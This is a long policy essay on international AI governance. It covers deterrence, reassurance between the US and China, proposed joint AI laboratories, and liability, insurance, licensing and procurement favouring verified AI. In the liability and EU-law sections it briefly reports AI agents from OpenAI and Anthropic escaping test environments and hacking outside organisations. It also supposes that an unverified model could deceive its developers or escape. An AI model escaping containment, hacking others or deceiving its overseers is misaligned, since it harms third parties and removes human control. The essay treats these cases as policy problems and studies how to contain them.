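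Dalrymple's game suggests another weakness in deterrence by sabotage. Suppose both players put the accident risk of mainstream AI at 20 percent. A lone racer then has an expected payoff of 0.79, compared with 0.66 under mutual restraint. If sabotage merely stops the racer and lets the safe design win, the racer still gets about 0.65, almost as much as under restraint, so sabotage would have to succeed about 98 percent of the time to deter it. If the racer also suffered a punishment that reduced its payoff to zero, a 17 percent chance of success would be enough. Deterrence therefore depends less on disabling the racer's systems than on the threats at the top of the escalation ladder, which are also the most likely to start a war.

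### Reassuring rivals

A rival may refuse limits on AI, or attack first, because it fears how the leading state will use its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper calls this strategy restraint, although the strategy would not limit what American companies build.

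Patell and Guest think that, for two reasons, reassurance would be very hard if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. A promise is believable if the country making it would lose more than it could gain by breaking it, but powerful AI could make the gains enormous. Governments and their aims also change, so a sincere promise by one president is little evidence of what the next will do.

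Reassuring rivals becomes easier when they are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would use that advantage to destroy the rival. The overall chance is 12.5 percent. If reassurance lowered only the last figure to 20 percent, the total would fall to 5 percent, which might be low enough to make war unattractive. The leading country could also make some hostile actions technically difficult for itself instead of just promising not to take them. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees, but consider several of the more effective mechanisms speculative.

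A proof of safety could show that a particular system cannot attack a rival's power grid, but inspectors would still have to look for other systems.

### Could middle powers act first?

If the leading countries refuse restraints, others could begin without them. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and several co-authors proposed in 2025 that middle powers form a coalition against superintelligence and press the superpowers to join. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have leverage because they control essential steps in making advanced chips, and together they could slow the supply to everyone, including American laboratories.

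Taiwan and South Korea would take a large risk by halting new chip supplies, because they rely on the United States for protection and Washington claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A halt would also leave millions of existing chips running. The November rule, under which the United States now imposes licence requirements on Malaysia and the other four countries, shows how unequal the relationship is. A middle-power coalition could more realistically prepare inspections, refuse to host relocating firms and draft an agreement for the leaders to sign after a serious accident.

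### Where the United States and China stand

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and China made two written commitments on AI, neither of which limits what either country may build. They agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from both sides, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms both commitments. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed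 to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Most of what is known about the November meeting comes from remarks. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the dialogue would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would restrict how armed forces use AI but not how capable AI systems become.

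At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi's call does not commit China to a cap. Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip curbs to test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

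At present, then, both of the states that MIRI's coalition needs most are outside any binding limit.

### What verified AI adds against a holdout

Verified AI can protect coalition members while they pressure a holdout. A country whose power grid and banks can survive a cyberattack has less to fear from a holdout's AI agents or from retaliation for sanctions, so it can keep up the pressure for longer.

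Because ARIA's tools are free, the holdout could also use them to secure its own data centres. Its training runs would then be harder to sabotage by hacking, and the coalition would have to rely on insiders, tampered hardware or bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues expect strikes on data centres to be unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough. Good verified software would make cyberattacks less likely to be enough, and could therefore make a confrontation more violent.

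Unlike a leading state, a small state that refused at first might join later if its neighbours had used verified systems for years and it wanted the same help.

### How long could a coalition hold?

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the holdout's chips. Let D be the computing that a catastrophically dangerous system would need with today's methods, N the number of H100s the holdout can use together, and r the factor by which better methods reduce the required computing each year. At the practical speed used earlier, one H100 performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year. A one-year training run becomes sufficient after t years, where

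$$t=\frac{\ln\!\big(D/(1.26\times10^{22}\,N)\big)}{\ln r}$$

Nobody knows D. The table assumes it is 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times Aguirre's cap. The last column also assumes that a ban on research cuts yearly progress from a factor of 3 to 1.5.

| Holdout's H100s | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 years | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 11 years |
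| 100,000 | 2 years | 5 years |
| 1,000,000 | Already possible | Already possible |

These figures assume that the holdout's stock of chips stays the same and that nobody stops the project by sabotage or force. If a fifth of the chips failed each year without replacement, a holdout with 10,000 chips would need 24 years rather than 11. If it could double its stock every year, it would need 4. Controlling factories and limiting research therefore matter about as much as finding the chips a holdout already has.

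Verified software and other defences can also add time. If they meant that only a system needing ten times as much computing could cause a catastrophe, they would add about two years to every case with fast progress and almost six with slow progress. The holdout with 100,000 chips would then need about 4 years with fast progress or 11 with slow progress. A leading state with a million chips would need about 2 or 5 years, or less if it could also make its own chips.

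## Would building safe AI jointly help?

States may accept limits on AI more readily if they own a share of the AI that is built. Several groups have therefore proposed that governments develop advanced AI together, usually while restricting it everywhere else.

### What a joint project could add to restraint

A joint project could reduce the fear of a rival's breakthrough. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short forum essay, argues that people will probably recognize only in hindsight when AI became militarily decisive. A government that cannot tell how close its rival is may attack early to be safe. If both governments have staff in the same laboratory, each knows how far the work has progressed. The essay adds that the economic gains are similar whether states cooperate or not. This claim is more plausible for a state that is behind than for the leader, which might otherwise have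 kept most of the gains.

Dalrymple's game gives a rough idea of how much sharing would help. Two players who race expect a payoff of 0.28 each. If they instead built unverified AI together, with a 50 percent accident risk, and each gained as much as a sole winner would, each would expect 0.50. Sharing alone would close more than half of the gap between racing and mutual restraint with verified AI, which has a payoff of 0.66.

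A joint project also brings together people and equipment that no single country has. According to *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many already work for American companies, so their home countries would have to persuade them to return. Belfield points out that American allies could also contribute their chip industries and share the cost.

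### How the designs differ

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest arrangement. One international laboratory would have a monopoly on advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from training models above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Taking control* (2023) argues that this cap would let the laboratory do safety research without having to race. Miotti later included a joint laboratory, called GUARD, in *A Narrow Path*. One reader described that plan as a Manhattan Project for AI focused on stability, with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions. Those sales would help pay for the laboratory but would also give its owners a reason to hurry.

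Other proposals are modeled on CERN. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes a single civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) work out a European version that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. Two independent expert boards would check its work.

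Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global satellite communications system. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Belfield prefers a partnership of the American government, its allies and private companies, like the one that built the F-35 fighter. Another plan from 2026 would move most frontier computing to a few sites that an international body and its member states would both monitor.

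| Design | Members | Who decides | Location and security | Must others stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all states, perhaps led by the US and China | No voting rule proposed | One isolated site in a neutral country, such as Singapore | Yes, above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| CERN for AI | EU and EEA states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Member states | Protected in-house teams for sensitive work | No |
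| Intelsat for AGI | The US and eight allies; others may buy shares | The US has 52% of the votes; major decisions need two-thirds | Half the computing in the US; every founder has an off switch | Members must, above 10²⁷ FLOP, unless the project approves |
| Belfield's partnership | The US, democratic allies and companies | The US, after consulting the others | American sites under American security agencies | Not at first; other projects join later |
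| Monitored sites (2026) | All willing states | An international executive that members can check | A few remote sites with shared off switches | Yes, above an adjustable threshold |

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of public laboratories so that no single organization would control the most powerful AI. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a single site but mention a similar alternative, in which fewer than ten coordinated laboratories would each choose their own scientific direction.

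A joint project's effect on the race depends mostly on whether other developers must stop. Without a ban on them, a European laboratory could do valuable safety research but would also be one more competitor at the frontier. An allied project could make China more afraid, since it would combine the chips and talent of all China's main rivals. Belfield replies that having so many partners would make it hard for an American president to plan a surprise attack in secret. He ranks the allied project ahead of purely private or national ones on five of seven criteria, including safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. He considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

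### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

Governments have tried once before to put a dangerous technology under common ownership. In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international Atomic Development Authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. It would license harmless uses and inspect all countries, and no state could veto punishing a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its small stock once the system was working.

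Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order: states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

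Each side had asked the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. American scientists would have kept their knowledge in either case. A better sequence of steps might not have saved Baruch's plan, because Stalin was already determined to have a bomb.

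*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites the Atomic Development Authority as a precedent for an international body that would hold and share advanced AI. The order of steps is a problem here too. Hausenloy and colleagues would start with national bans in the United States and a few other countries, then agree on a treaty and set up the laboratory. The leading countries would therefore have to stop first and trust the others not to use the time to catch up.

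Forethought's order is easier for the United States to accept. The other founders would stop their own frontier training, while the United States would keep a majority of votes and half the computing. The members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the precedent for this plan. In 1964, the United States obtained 60.1 percent of Intelsat's votes under quick interim terms, in return for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped its share at 40 percent. But in 1973 the United States still needed other countries to use its satellites and host ground stations. A country that already controlled AGI might need its partners much less.

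Belfield's partnership would begin with a pilot project, absorb the remaining private and national projects if the pilot went well, and seek agreements with adversaries last. Postponing the hard concessions avoids a deadlock at the start, but China would then face much the same choice as the Soviet Union did in 1946, because a rival alliance would already be ahead and asking it to accept controls.

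Small matched steps would be safer for both sides. For example, the United States and China could each move 5 percent of their AI chips to a joint site where neither could start a training run alone, then check the result before moving more. Either could leave after any step without losing much. But this could take years, and the United States would still give up more chips than China at each step.

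### Would the laboratory build what the cap forbids?

A laboratory exempt from the cap could build the AI that the cap is meant to prevent. MAGIC would start by experimenting with models like GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 20 times the limit for everyone else. Forethought's project would go much further, paying for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt and eventually building superintelligence. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development, because it thinks a large lead would let the project pause at the most dangerous points.

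A monopoly removes competition as a reason to cut corners, but the owners may still cut them to get results. In Dalrymple's game, even with no rival, joint owners who put the accident risk of unverified AI below about 34 percent would expect a higher payoff from building it than from keeping to verified AI.

Defenders of MAGIC reply that the laboratory would build only systems it could prove safe. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that it first build provably safe models that match existing ones, then slowly expand the safe models' abilities. If the proof failed, the laboratory would stop and wait for new evidence. They concede that little evidence yet supports the safer designs they have in mind.

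This reply works well for narrow systems, but they hardly need an exemption. A power-grid controller, for example, can often stay below the cap, and its owner can verify it in an ordinary laboratory. The exemption matters mainly for large general models, which nobody can yet prove safe. Researchers would probably have to train some unverified models to learn how to prove them safe, and a dangerous one could deceive its developers or escape during that research.

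The case for an exemption is stronger for a large model that only writes proofs. The laboratory could keep it disconnected from the internet and let out only proofs that a small, verified program had checked. Staff could still be manipulated or steal the model, but it would have far fewer ways to do harm than an agent on the open internet. This case is weaker than it was in 2023, though, because ordinary commercial models have become good at writing proofs.

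A second limit could apply to the laboratory itself. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would allow very high-risk AI to be developed only in an international laboratory, and would ban everyone, including the laboratory, from developing AI that poses an extreme risk until there were sufficient safety measures. Outside inspectors would have to enforce this ban, because otherwise the laboratory's managers would be judging their own work.

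### Power, delay and leaks

A single laboratory with the world's best AI would give great power to whoever controlled it. Forethought's voting rules would only partly solve this. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding countries (six of nine). But companies could buy up to 23 percent of the shares without getting votes. If they bought the full 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to meet the two-thirds voting requirement alone. The founders' consent would then be the only check, and Forethought's draft treaty omits the consent requirement. The original Intelsat had a stronger rule, under which important decisions needed 12.5 percent of the votes in addition to the American share.

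Forethought also proposes encrypting the model weights, dividing them among the founders and giving each founder's leaders an off switch for the data centres. These measures would make it harder for the United States to seize the project. But the weights usually have to be decrypted while a model runs, so a government that controlled a data centre might copy them before anyone reacted.

Shared control can also slow a project. Belfield thinks voting among partners would risk gridlock, which is one reason he leaves the final decision to the US government. His own model, the F-35 programme, is notorious for delays and cost overruns. Intelsat was much faster. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage by 1969, although its American manager had ordered that first satellite before the agreement.

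The rules can require broad consent to start a dangerous training run and much less to stop it, because delay is useful beforehand but harmful once something has gone wrong. Under the 2026 plan for monitored sites, about 30 percent of the members could switch off the computing. But a minority could also use this power to win concessions on unrelated issues.

Secrets may be the hardest thing to share safely. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from leaking out of a multinational project. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. But Belfield notes that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the project's most damaging Soviet spy, was a British citizen. Even safety research could be dangerous if leaked.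 Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest models far more capable. They would vet research before sharing it even with member states, which protects secrets but gives members less of the reassurance they joined for.

### What exists in 2026

The joint efforts that have begun are far smaller than these proposals. In the thesis for ARIA's programme, Dalrymple lists joint workshops, working groups, shared funding and information exchange as possible forms of international cooperation. Bengio became the programme's scientific director (ARIA, *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director*), but its main investment is still British. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for widely used software and hardware, partly to build lasting expertise in the UK. The projects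 could supply tools to a joint laboratory, but they don't give other states a vote or require anyone to stop developing general AI agents.

Bengio also launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It is developing "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and could block risky actions by other AI systems. In that role it would resemble a gatekeeper, but it would rely on its own estimate of the risk instead of a proof. LawZero is a private laboratory without member states, and its starting funds were about a thousandth of what the European CERN proposal would cost.

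The UK's AI Security Institute comes closer to joint public funding. In 2025, it started the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million, with partners including Canada's AI safety institute and several companies. Peter Kyle, then the British science secretary, called for a coordinated global approach, according to Security World Market's *AI Security Institute joins forces to safeguard AI development*. The project gives grants to separate research teams and does not run a common laboratory.

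The European Union has started RAISE, a scheme to support AI in science, with a pilot budget of about €107 million. The Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar* argues that a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI. RAISE's pilot budget is about a third of 1 percent of what Petropoulos and colleagues propose. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of a real pan-European research centre.

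American and Chinese scientists work together on research priorities. The steering committee for the Singapore report by Casper and Mindermann includes Bengio, Russell and Tegmark as well as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit either government to share money, chips or a laboratory.

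## How far can liability, licensing and procurement go without a treaty?

A government can make unverified AI more expensive or harder to sell without any other state's consent. It can make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, require them to get a licence before training or releasing a system, and buy only verified systems for critical uses. All three could favour verified AI, but current law hardly uses them that way.

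### Liability and its safe harbours

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes treating building and running highly capable, general and autonomous AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a legal category that already covers blasting with explosives. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to show that the developer was careless. It would also be joint and several, so victims could collect the whole award from any one responsible party. Suppose a start-up with $1 billion adapts a large company's model, and the resulting agent does $10 billion of damage. If a court held both responsible, the large company might have to pay the $9 billion that the start-up could not, which gives it a reason to check what its customers build. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence.

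A developer that qualifies for a safe harbour would face only ordinary liability, which in the United States usually requires fault. One safe harbour covers AI that is guaranteed to be safe. Others cover AI that is weak, narrow or passive, or that uses at most a tenth of the computing Aguirre's caps allow, and these reduce the incentive to verify. A power-grid controller does one fixed job, so it would qualify as narrow without a proof of safety. A general coding agent would need a proof, but nobody can yet produce one for such an agent. To reward verification of narrow systems, lawmakers would have to offer something more, such as a limit on damages.

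Ordinary liability can also encourage companies to use formally verified software. In 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios. Most tugs had none, but the court reasoned that radios were cheap and would have warned of a storm. If a verified encryption library costs little more than an unverified one, a court could likewise hold a company liable for choosing the unverified one.

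American courts may be able to go further without a new statute. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that existing law on ultrahazardous activities fits advanced AI. The article responded to the hacks of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is legally unsettled.

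The same case shows how hard it can be to find the responsible party. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was behind the breach. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that an agent that pays for its own servers might have no owner to sue. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that strict liability could also curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Both effects are plausible, because a developer cannot supervise everyone who downloads its model, and a company that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the work itself.

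### When the damage exceeds the firm's assets

Liability works poorly for disasters that would bankrupt the firm responsible. If an AI system has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year. A firm with $20 billion in assets can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million a year.

Now suppose the firm could cut the risk by 90 percent by spending $30 million a year on verification. Society would gain $90 million a year, but the firm would save only $18 million, so it would not do it. Insurance that pays out on top of the firm's own assets can change this, if the insurer sets the premium according to the firm's actual risk:

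| Firm | Most that victims can collect | Expected cost per year | Saved by verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full | $100 billion | $100 million | $90 million |
| $20 billion in assets, uninsured | $20 billion | $20 million | $18 million |
| The same firm with $2 billion of insurance | $22 billion | $22 million | $19.8 million |
| The same firm with $20 billion of insurance | $40 billion | $40 million | $36 million |

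Only the first and last firms would save enough to justify spending $30 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) estimates that about $20 billion is also the most that anyone can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay more than the firm in the example, since Trout puts their net assets at hundreds of billions of dollars each. Even they could not pay for a catastrophe costing many trillions, and no one would be left to bring a claim after human extinction.

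### What compulsory insurance would change

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failures. A developer can therefore be well insured against ordinary lawsuits but have no cover for a catastrophe.

A badly designed insurance requirement would do little about catastrophic risk. If the law required many firms to carry about $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude catastrophes, insurers would exclude them. The largest developers would buy their policies from "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little reason to challenge it. Trout would instead require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, and would not let them use captives.

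Insurers would probably not offer this voluntarily. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects cover of a few hundred million dollars to cost 6 to 10 percent of the policy's limit, and cover much above $500 million to be unavailable. Governments could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to make insurance companies form a joint pool if the developers did not. The nuclear industry has similar arrangements. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on an engineering score.

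At these prices, a proof might be worth more to an insurer than to a court. A $300 million policy at 6 percent would cost $18 million a year, while the expected payout in the example is $300,000. Much of the difference reflects uncertainty, so an insurer could offer a large discount for evidence that reduced it. But Trout cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers can tell how much riskier one AI company is than another, because insurers have struggled to do this for cyberattacks.

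Insurers can still set conditions, as cyber insurers do when they require extra login checks. An AI insurer could require a verified barrier around every test environment. Proving that an agent cannot get through a barrier is much easier than proving that the agent is safe, and ARIA has already asked its teams for software of this kind. Such conditions might matter more than the premium, since even $2 billion of cover barely changes the financial incentive in the example.

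An earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), proposed copying nuclear law more closely by making only the developer strictly liable, up to a limit. This would be easier to insure than Aguirre's joint liability, but the public would bear any loss above the limit. For disasters too large for private insurers, Trout suggests that the government charge developers premiums based on their risk. The premium would work as a tax on risk, and a developer could lower it by proving its system safer.

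### Licences that ask for numbers

A licensing agency can demand evidence before anyone is harmed. If it sets a numerical limit on rare disasters, testing alone will rarely be enough. To show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance of major harm is below p, a developer needs n years of operation without such harm, where

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a licensing agency limits an AI system's risk of failure to 1 in 10,000 per year, showing compliance from operating records alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 years without a failure. Running 30,000 copies for one year would not be equivalent, because the copies share the same faults and a rare situation that triggers one might not arise for any of them that year. A proof can cover such situations if the world model includes them. A numerical limit therefore favours verified AI, unless the agency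 also accepts an expert's estimate that the risk is low.

The agency could also reward verification with faster approval. Once it has approved a world model and a specification, it could approve each update to a verified system as soon as the new proof passes. An unverified system would have to repeat its tests after each update.

### Where proofs and certificates already earn credit

Aviation regulators accept formal proofs in place of some tests of aircraft software, under a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, the main industry standard. Airbus had already replaced some tests with proofs for some of the A380's software. Manufacturers can still get software approved without proofs, so the incentive to use them is the saving on tests. The standard requires evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked the code, but it sets no maximum failure rate for software. A licence for general AI with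 a numerical limit would therefore require more than aviation regulators require of software.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying computer security, has seven levels of assurance, the highest of which requires a formally verified design. Participating governments recognize each other's certificates, but for most products only at the lowest levels. A company with a top-level certificate from one country may therefore have to satisfy another country's experts separately.

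Private certification can become almost compulsory without a licensing law. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recounts how Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organization, achieved this in the 1890s by getting its standards into building codes, insurance requirements and retailers' policies. A manufacturer that refused to take part would struggle to insure or sell its product. Underwriters Laboratories relied on tests, but insurers could likewise demand proofs for products simple enough to have them.

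### Governments as buyers

Procurement could help verified AI sooner than liability or licensing could, because a government can change what it buys without regulating anyone else. For example, it could decide that from 2029 public water and power companies may connect their control systems to the internet only through verified devices.

Large orders also spread the fixed cost of a proof. At $4 per line, which is consistent with the recent figures for encryption software, proofs for a device with 50,000 lines of code would cost $200,000. That is expensive for a single substation, but it comes to $200 each for 1,000 substations. Writing the specification costs extra, though the buyers can share that cost too.

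The US Defense Department tried to create such a market in the 1980s. Its "Orange Book" graded computer systems by security, and the top class required formal methods in the design. Very few products reached it. Digital Equipment Corporation built a system for that class but cancelled it in 1990, partly because it expected too few customers. A standard is therefore of little use unless the government also commits to buying products that meet it.

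Procurement has little effect on the race to build general agents. An AI company could sell verified firewalls to a government and use the profits to train its next unverified agent. The government could refuse to buy anything from such a company, but it would lose access to the best models, and the company might earn far more from private customers.

### The law in December 2026

None of the main laws in force or about to take effect gives developers a specific legal advantage for proving a system safe.

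| Rule | Status | Main requirement | Credit for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Transparency; for the most capable models, assessing and reducing risk | None specified, but a proof can serve as evidence |
| EU product liability directive | National laws due by 9 December 2026 | Compensation for harm from defective products, without proof of fault | Indirect: a proof may help show that the product was not defective |
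| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties; yearly independent audits from 2028 | None, though an auditor could consider one |
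| US review before release | Voluntary since June 2026 | Government access up to 30 days before release | Unknown |

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. It may soon use these powers against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke out of tests and hacked other organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its questions. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during internal tests. If the Act does not cover them, the Commission will have little power over general agents until someone offers them for sale.

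A code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one of the code's commitments, which requires a company to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each serious risk. This makes it harder for managers to ignore a danger, but it deals more with how the company is organized than with how strong its evidence is.

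According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the EU's product liability directive makes a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable for harm to people even if the firm is not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. The European Commission proposed a broader directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In the European Parliament, Socialists and Greens want new liability rules, while the centre-right considers the AI Act sufficient (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In the United States, senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

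The three American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), one percent of the yearly expected harm in the example above. Illinois goes furthest because it will be the first state to require yearly independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for common transparency rules, government evaluations before release and support for independent assessments. A developer could satisfy all of these measures without proving that its system is safe.

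The White House opposes state rules on AI development and asked Congress in March not to create a new federal regulator, Ferguson reports. Its own review of models before release is officially voluntary. But ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) therefore calls the system licensing in practice. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, so developers cannot count on a proof to speed up approval.

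### How far domestic rules reach abroad

A large market can impose its rules on foreign companies that want to sell there. After the EU adopted its privacy law in 2016, companies such as Apple and Google changed their policies, and the law influenced rules in at least 120 countries. AI rules could spread similarly, but so far they differ widely, and a safety case written for one regulator may not satisfy another. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same subjects, but only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold to decide which models are covered.

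How strict a rule can be depends on how much a company would lose by leaving. A company gains by leaving if complying with the rule would cost it more than being shut out of the market. A duty to publish safety plans might cost 1 percent of its potential profits, so a single large market can enforce it. A rule that allowed only verified AI could cost far more. If verified AI earned 5 percent of what unconstrained AI would, the minimum in ARIA's original plan, the rule would cost the company 95 percent of its potential profits. The countries with the rule would then have to account for more than 95 percent of those potential profits to keep the company from leaving. In practice, a company might still stay because it could not move its data centres or buy enough chips elsewhere.

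*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to make the shared market larger. An international organization would certify whole countries, and national regulators would keep supervising companies. To qualify, a country would have to license large training projects, the firms that run them and large data centres, and show that it enforced its rules. Certified countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries and would not export AI chips to them.

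Aviation and shipping already work in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls short. Ports may detain ships from countries that fail to meet shipping standards. Trager and colleagues would also make enforcement a condition of certification. Countries usually hope others will punish violators, but under this rule a country that did not block uncertified imports would risk losing its own certificate. If a very large market left the system, however, others might follow.

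AI products are harder to check than aircraft because airport officials can see where a plane comes from, but customs officers cannot tell whether an uncertified agent helped design a car or write its software. Proofs would help with some products, because an importing country could check them without trusting the exporter's regulator.

A small group of countries could start such a system without a treaty, through their own import and licensing laws. Trager and colleagues point out that the organization running the internet's domain names also began without a treaty. The system would still depend on other states' cooperation.

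### What one state can do alone

Any state can require verified software in its own power grid, and it benefits even if no other state does. It can also make local companies insure themselves and compensate victims. But most states have no leading AI laboratory to license.

The United States has several AI developers, so federal law alone could stop the race between American companies. In Dalrymple's game, a penalty of more than 0.20 on racing makes safe design the best choice whatever the rival does, and Congress could impose such a penalty on every American developer at once. The penalty would have to be a licence requirement or a ban. Liability would be too weak because the accident in the game leaves everyone with a payoff of zero or less, including the victims who would have to collect damages.

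The United States and China could each restrain their own companies but not the other's, and Chinese laboratories could soon catch up with American ones. Control over market access gives each country little influence over the other's most dangerous projects, since a laboratory can use one agent to build the next without selling either. Even a worldwide system of certified markets would not cover AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. Trager and colleagues exclude such AI because they expect military arms control to be slower and harder.
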